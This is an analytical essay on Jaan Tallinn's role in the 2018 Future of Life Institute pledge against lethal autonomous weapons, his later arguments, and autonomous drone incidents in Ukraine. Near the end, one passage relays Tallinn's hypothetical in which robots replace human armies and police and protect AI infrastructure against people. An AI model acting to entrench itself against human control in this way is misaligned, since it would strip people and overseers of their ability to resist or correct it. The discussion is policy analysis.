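# Jaan Tallinn and the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

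## What Tallinn signed and how the press reported it

The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge is a short public statement whose signatories promise to have no part in weapons that choose and kill people on their own. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote it and announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. The signatories included Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who had helped found the institute four years earlier.

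According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) biographical page *Jaan Tallinn*, he was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and is an angel investor. FLI held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, and its *Our history* page credits the founding to its board members. FLI's *Our people* still lists Tallinn on the board. TIME magazine cited his founding and funding of both FLI and CSER when it put him on its 2026 philanthropy list, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*.

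A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person making or approving that decision. In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, the release with which FLI launched the pledge, Conn (2018) defined these weapons by whether a person takes the last step of authorising lethal force. Her definition excluded the drones of 2018, because people controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

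This test gives questionable results in some cases. MIT News credits The Verge's report on the pledge to James Vincent, and MacSurfer (2018) carries it in full. The report includes the example of a gun turret that picks out people as targets but cannot fire until an operator agrees, and the operator agrees every time. By Conn's test, the turret is not a lethal autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision, even if that person contributes nothing else. Conn's exclusions appear only in the release. The pledge itself has no definition beyond a passing phrase about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

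### The text, clause by clause

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) begin by accepting that AI will have a growing role in armed forces, and they ask people to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. They say the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine". The pledge does not rule out all military work, so a signatory could write software for supply convoys without breaking it.

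The signatories first give a moral reason, that machines would make decisions to kill "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable". The blame would fall either on someone who did not make the decision, such as a commander or a programmer, or on no one. The signatories assert this without arguing for it. They do not explain why a commander who sends out such a weapon could not answer for what it does, as commanders do for other weapons.

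The pledge gives more space to the practical reason. Killing people has usually involved some risk to the attacker, some effort, and some trace of who did it. The signatories expect autonomous weapons to remove all three, which would make the weapons powerful instruments of violence and oppression, especially if their owners connected them to surveillance and data systems. In support, the signatories cite the agreement of thousands of AI researchers, which shows opinion in the field but is only weak evidence of how armies or armed groups would behave.

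The pledge then argues that one group acting alone could set off an arms race, which the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage. It calls for stigmatising such a race as well as preventing it, so its purpose extends beyond the signatories' own conduct to making these weapons disreputable. It also says the weapons have "characteristics quite different" from nuclear, chemical and biological ones, but does not specify the differences.

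The signatories then call on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons". Their text does not contain the word "ban". The word appears below it, in a separate paragraph listing countries that have endorsed a ban, which FLI introduces as independent of the pledge. The distinction is small, since laws against a weapon come close to a ban, but a signatory could accept a treaty that severely restricted these weapons without outlawing all of them.

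Because such laws do not exist, the signatories personally promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The promise covers much more than engineering. Someone who has never written targeting code could break it by selling such a weapon. The text has no end date, no penalty and no body to check compliance. It also does not define "support", which is a more serious gap for an investor than for a programmer.

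There is little doubt that Tallinn signed these words. Vincent and Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* both reprinted the pledge in full when it came out, and both reprints match the wording on FLI's site in 2026. The institute did later update the paragraph about countries. Conn counted 26 governments in favour of some type of ban at the launch, and the page now lists 30, adding El Salvador, Jordan, Morocco and Namibia.

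### The launch and the numbers

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and then FLI's president, announced the pledge at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which by Conn's account draws more than 5,000 researchers. Two of the conference's organisers, the Swedish AI Society and the European Association for AI, had signed it. The timing also had a diplomatic purpose. States had been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and were due to meet again that August. Conn wrote that signatories hoped the pledge would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement.

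Conn reported that over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed at launch. Other accounts give different figures, such as 150 organisations, probably because the list stayed open and writers consulted it at different times or rounded differently. The Washington Post, in a report that Fernando Fischmann's *Tech leaders* (2018) reproduces, counted 2,460 individuals in the launch week. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* reported more than 170 organisations. By 4 August the totals had reached 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals, according to Kumar (2018) in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*. Kumar repeated the launch figures of 36 and 90 countries, which suggests that nobody had recounted those. At the end of August, DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice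 from an information centre of the US Defense Department, put the number of organisations at nearly 300.

In August 2026 the counter on the pledge's page showed 5,218 signatures. It counts people and organisations together, so it is not strictly comparable with the early totals. But more than half of those signatures came in before the launch or within three weeks of it, and the number has grown slowly since.

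The same page is dated 6 June 2018, six weeks before the Stockholm announcement on 18 July. FLI had probably set the page up by then to gather names, since it could hardly have collected 2,400 in a day. But FLI's page dates are unreliable. Its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons is dated February 2016, more than six months after its release. The date of the Stockholm announcement is therefore the safer one to use for the pledge.

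### Tallinn's name on the list

Tallinn is the eighth individual listed under the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Above him are the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), then Elon Musk, Jeffrey Dean of Google, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics. Tallinn's entry reads "Founder, Skype; Kazaa; Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Future of Life Institute". The list is not alphabetical and appears to be ordered by prominence; Tegmark, who announced the pledge, is eighteenth. The entries are undated, but Tallinn had signed by 18 July, when several reporters named him.

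FLI, which organised the pledge, also signed it as an organisation, and at least two of its founders signed as individuals. These signatures make no real difference to a total in the thousands. Endorsements from Bengio and Gariepy show that the text persuaded people outside the institute, but Tallinn's does not, because he helped to found FLI and has funded it, so his support was to be expected.

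Tallinn's signature adds an obligation to FLI's. FLI committed itself as an institution, which does not cover what its board members do with their own money. Tallinn invests privately in technology companies, and by signing under his own name he extended the promise to those investments. He did so publicly, so others can compare his conduct with what he signed. As for his role in the wording, Conn names Tegmark and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, as organisers and does not mention Tallinn.

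### The letters of 2015 and 2017

Tallinn had taken a public position on these weapons before. In late July 2015, Walsh and the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented an open letter that FLI had helped to organise at that year's IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It also supplies the step missing from the 2018 text's argument, which is that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need costly, scarce materials, so any significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

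Tallinn signed that letter. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, which reprints part of the signatory list, lists him as co-founder of Skype, CSER and FLI, and CSER also named him as a signatory. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories at the launch. The letter now has 34,378 signatories, more than six times as many as the pledge. One possible reason is that people who signed the letter were stating an opinion, while the pledge required a commitment, though the totals alone cannot establish this.

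The second letter, in August 2017, went to the states meeting under the CCW. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries had signed it at launch, and UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* later put the number at 137 from 28 countries. Tallinn is not on the list that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The only Estonian listed is Markus Järve, founder of the company Krakul. Tallinn's absence means little, because the letter was written on behalf of people whose companies were building AI and robotics, and he was by then better known as a funder and investor.

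Both letters addressed governments and required nothing of their signatories, so the 2018 pledge was the first of the three documents in which Tallinn himself made a promise.

### The coverage

Conn's press release for FLI highlights seven individuals: Hassabis, Musk, Russell, Bengio, Walsh, the roboticist Anca Dragan and the British MP Alex Sobel. Tallinn is not among them, although four of the seven appear below him on the list. Conn gives no reason for the choice, but Tallinn's support may well have seemed less newsworthy because he was a founder of FLI.

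Reporters singled him out anyway, mostly for Skype. Vincent and The Next Web's *DeepMind, Skype, and Tesla founders pledge never to build killer robots* (2018) both called him "Skype founder Jaan Tallinn" without connecting him to FLI. Silicon Republic put Skype first in its headline, *Skype and DeepMind founders pledge not to make lethal AI weapons*. Common Dreams' *World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge* listed the "Skype founder" among the high-profile supporters, and the Washington Post, in the text that Fernando Fischmann reposted, called him "Skype co-founder"; neither connected him to FLI. Vincent and The Next Web named the signatories in the same order, so one probably drew on the other or both drew on a common source.

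Gizmodo disclosed Tallinn's connection to FLI, calling him "Skype co-founder and FLI member". That is accurate, but "member" understates his role as a founder with a seat on the board. CNN, the Guardian, Forbes and Newsweek also covered the pledge and may have disclosed the connection too.

The omission mattered somewhat, because a reader of The Verge or the Post would have taken Tallinn for an outside technology founder supporting somebody else's campaign. But there is no sign that he or FLI hid anything. His entry on the public list names the institute, and Huddleston (2015) had already reported in Fortune, in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, that Tallinn co-founded it. Reporters also omitted some of his colleagues' ties to FLI. Vincent introduced Tegmark as a signatory and an MIT physicist without mentioning that he was president of FLI. Common Dreams gave Tegmark's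 post but described Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, only as a professor who had signed.

Several reports made other careless mistakes. The Next Web placed FLI in Stockholm, credited it with organising IJCAI, and wrote that the signatories had called for a global ban. Gizmodo attributed a line about a "clear and present danger" to the pledge, but it comes from Gariepy's statement in the release. Vincent's report was the most sceptical. He consulted Paul Scharre, a military analyst, who thought the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy.

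Gizmodo was also the only one to get a comment from Tallinn. He said such weapons would suit terrorists and rogue states because they need few people and their users would be hard to trace.

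## Tallinn's case against autonomous weapons, 2018 to today

In a short comment to Gizmodo in July 2018, Tallinn called autonomous weapons a "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states because they need little manpower and their use would be hard to attribute. A small armed group has few soldiers and a rogue state has reason to fear retaliation, so the weapons would ease the main constraint on each.

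Tallinn then said that by supporting autonomous weapons, the existing military powers might end up handing their power to non-state actors and fringe groups. That follows only if the weapons spread beyond the armies that develop them. If only a rich state could build them, developing them would add to that state's power. Tallinn did not say why the weapons would spread, but the 2015 open letter, which he had signed, argues that mass production by major powers would feed a black market.

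The claim about attribution is the weaker of his two premises. Removing the operator reduces the number of people an attack needs, even if someone still has to build and launch the weapon, but it does not by itself hide who sent the weapon. Tallinn supported the claim only by comparing autonomous weapons with cyberattacks, which were already hard to attribute. Unlike malicious code, a drone can leave wreckage for investigators.

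Still, this argument appeals to the self-interest of military powers, so it might persuade a general who rejects the pledge's moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

### AI as delegation

Over the next few years Tallinn talked mostly about AI in general. In a 2020 episode of the podcast Manifold, he told its host, physicist Steve Hsu, that AI amounts to delegating human decisions to machines. He thought humanity was in the same position as a chief executive who delegates, and so gets more done but has less control over what happens next.

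A year later he briefly extended the idea to armed forces, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He said that adopting AI, whether for economic or military purposes, means delegating to systems that are not human and that become more competent over time. He expected competition to produce organisations in which people no longer make any decisions, and feared that these might behave very unethically because machines "do not care". He also wanted people to resist the immediate appeal of commercial and military uses, to allow more time for safety research.

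He made no argument about autonomous weapons in that interview, though one follows fairly easily. A commander who deploys such a weapon delegates a decision to kill to a machine that will carry out an order a soldier might refuse.

### The 2023 interview

Tallinn discussed weapons again in *Does artificial intelligence pose a risk to humans?*, an interview with Steve Clemons on Al Jazeera's The Bottom Line. Semafor published a post with the same title on 20 August 2023. Much of the interview was about machines overtaking people in general, but HotHardware's *Skype Founding Engineer Warns Of A Skynet AI Arms Race* quoted him at some length on armed forces.

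One of his arguments there was that a country in an arms race has little room to think about how to approach a new technology, because it has to go wherever the strategic advantage lies. Military use puts AI into a "literal arms race", he said, which makes it much harder for humanity to control where AI goes.

This argument covers more than the pledge, which concerns only one kind of weapon. If Tallinn was right about arms races, planning software could also intensify them, even if it never selected a target. Inquirer Technology's *Skype engineer fears we will enter an AI arms race* (2023) took him to mean that the world must prevent armies from exploring AI at all. HotHardware reported a milder view, that it was not too late to slow the military adoption of AI, much as countries had done with biological weapons. His quoted words fit the milder reading better.

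Tallinn also opposed autonomous weapons because he expected automated warfare to end in swarms of miniature drones that "anyone with money" could produce and release "without attribution". According to Inquirer Technology, he added that people might no longer be safe outdoors, because "swarms of slaughterbots" could chase them down. The word comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film that FLI helped produce. According to Gizmodo, it shows drones murdering thousands of university students whom an unknown attacker identified by facial recognition after they shared a video exposing corruption.

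Much of this repeats the 2018 argument in stronger terms. Tallinn had said that attribution would likely be hard, and he now spoke as if there would be none. He had named terrorists and rogue states as the likely users, but now said that anyone with enough money could use the weapons. He also said that anybody outdoors could be a victim.

### The Vienna keynote

Tallinn made his fullest case in his keynote at the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons, which Austria hosted on 29 and 30 April 2024. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, put attendance at more than 1,000 people, including officials from 144 nations. Other counts are slightly lower, such as the figure of over 900 in Future of Life Institute's *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*. Klare wrote for the June issue of a specialist arms-control journal, so his figures are probably the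 most complete.

According to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Tallinn spoke in the opening session, after the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, and a representative of the Holy See. He then joined a panel with Schallenberg, ministers from Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Norway, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger. The programme listed him as a co-founder of CSER and did not mention FLI beside his name, although FLI was campaigning for a treaty and two of its staff sat on other panels. Much of the press had also left out his connection to FLI in 2018.

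In the speech, which DailyAI quoted at length, Tallinn first addressed accuracy, asking delegates to be "wary of those who promise precision and predictability" in systems that use AI. He gave two examples of AI selecting the wrong thing: a system had mistaken a referee's bald head for a football, and self-driving cars had killed pedestrians because they could not recognise jaywalking. Silicon UK also reported both examples.

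Neither example involves a weapon or shows how often such systems fail. A defender of autonomous weapons would also ask whether they make more mistakes than soldiers do. But both machines seem to have failed in a situation their designers had not prepared them for, and a battlefield is likely to produce many such situations.

Tallinn said that accidental errors by autonomous weapons could "spark the kinds of wars that should never be waged". For that to happen, the country harmed by the error would have to mistake it for a deliberate attack or feel unable to ignore it. Klare reported that numerous experts in Vienna raised similar concerns, warning of attacks on civilians or unintended escalation. The difficulty of attributing attacks, which Tallinn had raised earlier, would increase the danger because a country that cannot tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong one. He did not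 make that connection in the passages DailyAI quoted.

He then said that even if engineers solved the problem of errors, weapons that could perfectly distinguish between people would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides and targeted killings" of people with specific characteristics. The premise is that anyone who wants to kill the members of a group must first find them, and accurate recognition makes this faster. His 2018 point about manpower suggests another reason. Mass killing has usually needed many willing participants, and autonomous weapons would reduce that number.

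Tallinn closed by saying that countries could leave an arms race if they had courage and foresight, because they had done so before. He gave no example there, but in 2023 he had pointed to biological weapons. Such a precedent shows that states are capable of restraint, but not that they would give up a weapon they expected to be useful.

### Weapons that fail and weapons that work

Tallinn warned that autonomous weapons would hit the wrong targets, and then that they would be dangerously good at finding the right ones. The two warnings are compatible because each depends on how well a weapon recognises people. A weapon that does this badly will kill some people whom nobody meant to kill, and it may start a war. Accurate recognition will give a government or an armed group an efficient means of killing a chosen population.

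Tallinn's point about genocide becomes stronger as recognition systems improve, so a manufacturer cannot answer both arguments by promising better software. The manufacturer may well keep that promise, but it would address only the problem shown by the bald referee.

Tallinn shows that accuracy alone does not make autonomous weapons safe, but not that every such weapon would do harm. Inaccurate weapons are dangerous even when the user means well, while the danger of accurate ones depends on who uses them and what for. In the hands of an army that obeys the law of war, an accurate weapon might never kill the wrong person or serve a genocide.

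The two arguments also lead to different rules. Concern about error could justify strict testing or a ban on unpredictable systems. Concern about genocide applies specifically to weapons that select people, so it supports banning those weapons even if they test well. A system that fires only at incoming missiles might still make a disastrous mistake, but nobody could use it to hunt down an ethnic group.

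### Incentives and a treaty

Tallinn also gave a reason to distrust those who promise precision. Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*, reported his view that spreading conflict and companies' financial incentives to promote AI made killer robots harder to control. "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity," he said. In the 2021 podcast, he had explained that venture capital firms manage other people's money and have a duty to maximise its return, even where the most profitable decision might harm humanity. As a technology investor, Tallinn knows these incentives first-hand and is subject to some of them himself.

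On the panel, he called the CCW "completely paralysed" because it acts only when every delegation agrees, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, called the process a dead end and wanted the UN General Assembly to negotiate a new treaty. Both men said states could meanwhile develop defences against autonomous weapons, which is consistent with FLI's 2018 definition, since it excluded purely defensive systems.

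Klare's account supports Tallinn's diagnosis of the CCW. Several countries, including Russia and the United States, had used its consensus rule to block binding restrictions. Most of the states in Vienna, including Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, preferred to negotiate outside the CCW. But Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered it the best forum. A treaty without them would omit some of the countries best able to build the weapons.

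Even some of the hosts doubted what a treaty could do. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who designed the conference, told Tirone that classical arms control does not work for autonomous weapons because they combine technologies that also have civilian uses. He suggested that countries might have to rely on export controls and existing humanitarian law. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, said that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming knowledge could already make drones capable of causing widespread casualties.

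This is awkward for Tallinn, who had said much the same in 2023. A treaty binds governments, so it would do little about drones that anyone with money can build from civilian parts. It would help more if military research and mass production make such drones cheap and effective, as the signatories of the 2015 letter expected. His proposal therefore depends on the unstated premise in his 2018 argument, that the weapons spread from armies to other users.

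### What the conference adopted

Austria, as chair, closed the meeting with a summary in its own name. Among points of "central importance" for future rules, the summary includes the recognition that "targeting people is the most pressing ethical issue". *Vienna Conference*, an account by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, notes that Tallinn had emphasised this in his keynote.

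His influence on the wording is harder to judge. The sentence appears in a list of points that speakers had raised, and Spoljaric Egger also called at the conference for bans on autonomous weapons that target humans. The ICRC has more influence with governments than an investor does. Tallinn probably helped draw attention to the issue, but Austria might well have included it without him.

The summary also committed states to less than its language might suggest. Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's key points and planned to send it to the UN Secretary-General, who was preparing a report on autonomous weapons. Dawn quoted the final statement as affirming a "strong commitment" to work for an international legal instrument. According to Klare, Schallenberg found a "strong convergence" on prohibiting systems that are ethically unacceptable or that armies cannot use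 lawfully, and on regulating the rest. The conference did not settle how to do this.

### From who has the weapons to whom they kill

In 2018 Tallinn worried that the wrong people would obtain autonomous weapons. What he told Gizmodo was consistent with responsible governments building the weapons and guarding them closely. In Vienna he objected to what the weapons do to their targets, whoever owns them. Governments have committed genocides, so keeping the technology away from terrorists would not resolve this objection. His position in the 2023 interview falls between these two, as he talked about both anonymous buyers and frightened pedestrians.

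His emphasis changed more than his views did. The pledge he signed in 2018 already warned of oppression by weapons connected to surveillance systems, and FLI's film had shown killers selecting victims by face a year earlier. He has not withdrawn the argument about terrorists. The setting probably explains part of the difference. In 2018 he was speaking to the technology press and aimed his warning at the major military powers, while his audience in Vienna included many countries more likely to face these weapons than to build them.

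The later argument is the better basis for a treaty because it identifies a class of weapon that states could prohibit. It also holds even if attacks can be attributed and the spread of the weapons can be controlled.

### Since Vienna

The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* reported that Tallinn saw these weapons, especially those that can target people, as an existential threat to humanity and wanted a ban, which the letter he signed in 2015 also called for. "Existential threat" is The Decoder's paraphrase, and it fits poorly with his other statements. In the 2021 podcast, he ranked AI, synthetic biology and unknown unknowns as the top existential risks, and he thought even nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. He may have meant that military competition would make AI itself uncontrollable, as he had argued in 2023.

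Tallinn has given autonomous weapons little space in his wider programme. In an episode of Manifold released in May 2024, Hsu asked him what policies would lead to a good outcome. He listed six, none of them about weapons: certification for data centres, speed limits on AI, liability laws, labels on AI output, committees with a veto, and global off switches.

Tallinn appears to have said little on the subject since then. When he returned to Manifold in late April 2026, his main worry was AI that could sustain itself without human help. The closest he came to autonomous weapons was a scenario in which the economy shifts towards serving AI and robots replace the human armies and police who enforce the law, so that people might be unable to resist the spread of data centres. He thought this particular sequence was not very likely because it involved too many steps. These robots would protect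 AI infrastructure against people in general, whereas the weapons in his Vienna keynote served human attackers.

Tallinn again argued that countries can hold back, this time citing human cloning, which companies could have made profitable, and the deliberate effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Neither is quite a case of leaving an arms race, because nobody was racing to clone people for military advantage, and non-proliferation limited the number of nuclear powers without disarming the main ones.

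In the same interview, Hsu asked whether public concern about job losses might help the campaign against extinction risk. Tallinn replied that people should say what they are actually worried about rather than switch to a neighbouring problem because the public finds it easier to understand. He added that the neighbouring problems also need attention. If he sees autonomous weapons as one of those problems, that would explain why he speaks against them when a conference invites him but otherwise says little about them.

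## The case against his view, and what the evidence shows

### A responsible chain of command

The US government holds that autonomous weapons can have lawful uses. Under a declaration on military AI that the State Department released in November 2023, armed forces may use such weapons if they follow international law and keep them "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Klare reported that the United Kingdom and several other allies also favoured voluntary limits. In November 2026 the US still largely wanted each state to impose its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

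The American view answers the pledge's moral objection about culpability by holding the commander who sends out the weapon culpable, much as a commander who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for it without having chosen each person it hits. The condition concerns who is responsible for the weapon and does not clearly require a person to approve each target, so an army could probably meet it with a weapon that the pledge rules out.

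Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, gives a reason why a commander might escape blame, which the pledge does not. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. When jamming cuts a drone's link, its operators can be judged only on what they did before launch, and they never saw the target. If the drone then kills someone and the death was unforeseeable, he thinks a prosecution is unlikely.

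That is a real gap in criminal law, but states could close much of it by making it an offence to launch such a weapon recklessly into an area that nobody can observe. This would take a new binding rule, which the US has opposed, so the American position is less convincing in practice than in principle.

### Rivals, precision and small countries

Pentagon officials also argue that other countries will build these weapons anyway. SecurityWeek reports in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that the US military wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and for underwater vehicles, to compete with rivals like China that could do the same. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of autonomous warfare that "someday it'll be real" and that early versions were already appearing.

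Michael gave two examples that are good arguments for autonomy. In one, the US might have 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. In the other, a laser might shoot down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Neither example counts against Tallinn, because both systems fire only at other weapons, and FLI's definition excludes such systems. Michael's complaint about case-by-case exceptions is harder to answer. He said he could not predict every use the military would have for AI over the next 20 years. He was talking about a company's terms of service, but anyone drafting a treaty that allowed some autonomous weapons and banned others would face the same difficulty.

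Tallinn accepts that rivals spur each other on, which is why he wants an agreement. He and Michael disagree mainly about whether rivals would keep to it.

Other defenders appeal to precision. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, Kramer describes some experts' view that armies should be required to put AI in future weapons. Unlike an unguided bomb, a weapon with a camera and trained software can check what it is about to hit, though imperfectly. Peter Bovet Emanuel of the Swedish Defence University compares AI with soldiers. In TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* (2026), an account of a panel at an Estonian defence conference, he says AI can be more neutral than a person because it "does not seek revenge".

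Tallinn's warning about genocide gives a law-abiding army no reason to prefer less accurate weapons. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), security strategist Matthew Rosenquist expects responsible governments to use autonomous weapons to protect their soldiers and hit military targets more precisely. He thinks the gravest danger is that other governments will use them against civilians, so he wants enforceable rules but not a general ban.

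The argument that countries need autonomous weapons is most persuasive for a small country with a large, hostile neighbour. Estonia, Tallinn's home country, has about 1.3 million people and borders Russia. Tallinn worried that weapons needing few people would suit terrorists, but they would suit a small army for the same reason. They also don't need remote pilots, whom both sides in Ukraine now target, and they can keep working when jamming makes remote control impossible.

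The Estonians on the TalTech panel were more cautious than this argument might suggest. Major Janar Pekarev of the Estonian Defence Forces said that destroying a target is technically simple, but deciding when and against whom to use force is hard. He asked the others whether they were prepared to let machines make that decision. Tanel Tammet, a professor of software science, said nobody should trust AI blindly, and he worried about systems in which a person is formally in charge but has no time to intervene. The claim that adopting AI is unavoidable came from the Dutch officer on the panel, Herwin Meerveld, who said people can no longer keep up with every stage of a decision. These were individual views, not Estonian government policy.

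### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two incidents in Ukraine allow a first check of Tallinn's predictions. The earlier one happened near Bakhmut in 2024 but became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist. Tom's Hardware reported in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line with a "Terminator Mode" switched on. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said.

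The evidence for the deaths is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report, says the software had to find and attack any target in a set area. Human pilots then flew other drones over the site and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The account comes from a manufacturer with products to sell, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) sensibly adds the words "if true".

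The later case is much better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city, and concluded that software had chosen the target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, lists their reasons. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was controlling it by radio, but it could still have been flying to preset coordinates. The contents of the onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, suggested that the drone could do more than that. The module was unencrypted, so the specialists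 could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that it then picked its own aiming point, most likely the propane tanks. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the account of what the software did still depends on Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, did tell Kramer that the module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

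Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on these weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. He compares the drone to the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles an area by itself and dives at any air-defence radar that is switched on. It seemed new to him that Russia had used such a drone, that the drone contained a widely available chip, and that civilians had died.

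The drone was also looking for propane tanks, not people, so a treaty that banned only weapons that select human targets would not have covered it. Tallinn's warning about genocide best supports that kind of treaty. The Bakhmut drones attacked anything they found, so they fit the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon much better.

### Who used the weapons, and who could tell

Tallinn expected autonomous weapons to be hard to trace and to benefit terrorists, rogue states and eventually anyone with money, at the expense of the major military powers.

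So far the known users are states, not armed groups acting on their own. Russia carried out the Zaporizhzhia strike, and Ukraine conducted the Bakhmut test. Meduza reports that Ukraine has also been testing self-targeting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths by late August 2026. Russia, which one could call a rogue state, is also one of the established military powers that Tallinn expected to lose out.

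This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because he did not say how soon the weapons would spread and they are still rare. Some of the conditions for their spread are already in place. A private company made the Bakhmut drones, and the module in the Russian ones costs a few hundred dollars. Sparrow sees the chip as a sign that others could develop the same capacity.

Tallinn's prediction about attribution has been less accurate. Investigators named the attacker in Zaporizhzhia with the help of physical evidence. Some of the Russian drones had failed to explode and were largely intact, with readable computers inside. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July strike.

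But this was an easy case, because Russia was already attacking Zaporizhzhia in waves and it was obvious without forensic work who had sent the drone. A single attack in a country at peace, using a drone with parts from ordinary shops and an encrypted computer, would test his claim more fairly. He was also right that autonomy removes one kind of trace, since investigators have no transmission to follow back to an operator when a drone sends no radio signals.

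It was harder to establish that a machine had chosen the target than who had launched the weapon. The Bakhmut test stayed out of public view for two years, until the manufacturer talked about it. This is a problem for Tallinn's proposed treaty, because a government could break a ban on autonomous weapons and say that a pilot had been in control.

### How well the machines chose

The Bakhmut test provides little evidence either way about Tallinn's warning against promises of precision. Kokhanovskyy's account does not establish how many of the drones found a target, or whether any hit something worthless. InternetUA notes that nobody knows how the ten drones compared with human-controlled ones.

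The test also left out the most difficult part of the job, telling a soldier from a civilian or a Russian from a Ukrainian, because the software attacked everything in the area. Tallinn's doubts were about that ability to discriminate, which "Everything will be dead", a claim about lethality, does not address. Ukraine apparently did not repeat the experiment. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions.

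The Zaporizhzhia case gives Tallinn more support. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and three people died, although the software had apparently been searching for propane tanks. The case resembles the examples Tallinn gave in Vienna, in that a machine met an obstacle it could not handle. Because the failure was in navigation, it does not show that the software mistook people for propane tanks. Other drones in the Russian tests failed to detonate, which suggests that the weapon as a whole was unreliable.

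The crash was only part of the cause, however. Russian operators had aimed an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city, and it might have killed more people if it had worked perfectly. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as on military recruitment centres. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. The choice of a petrol station should give a prosecutor some evidence of intent, whatever the software did afterwards.

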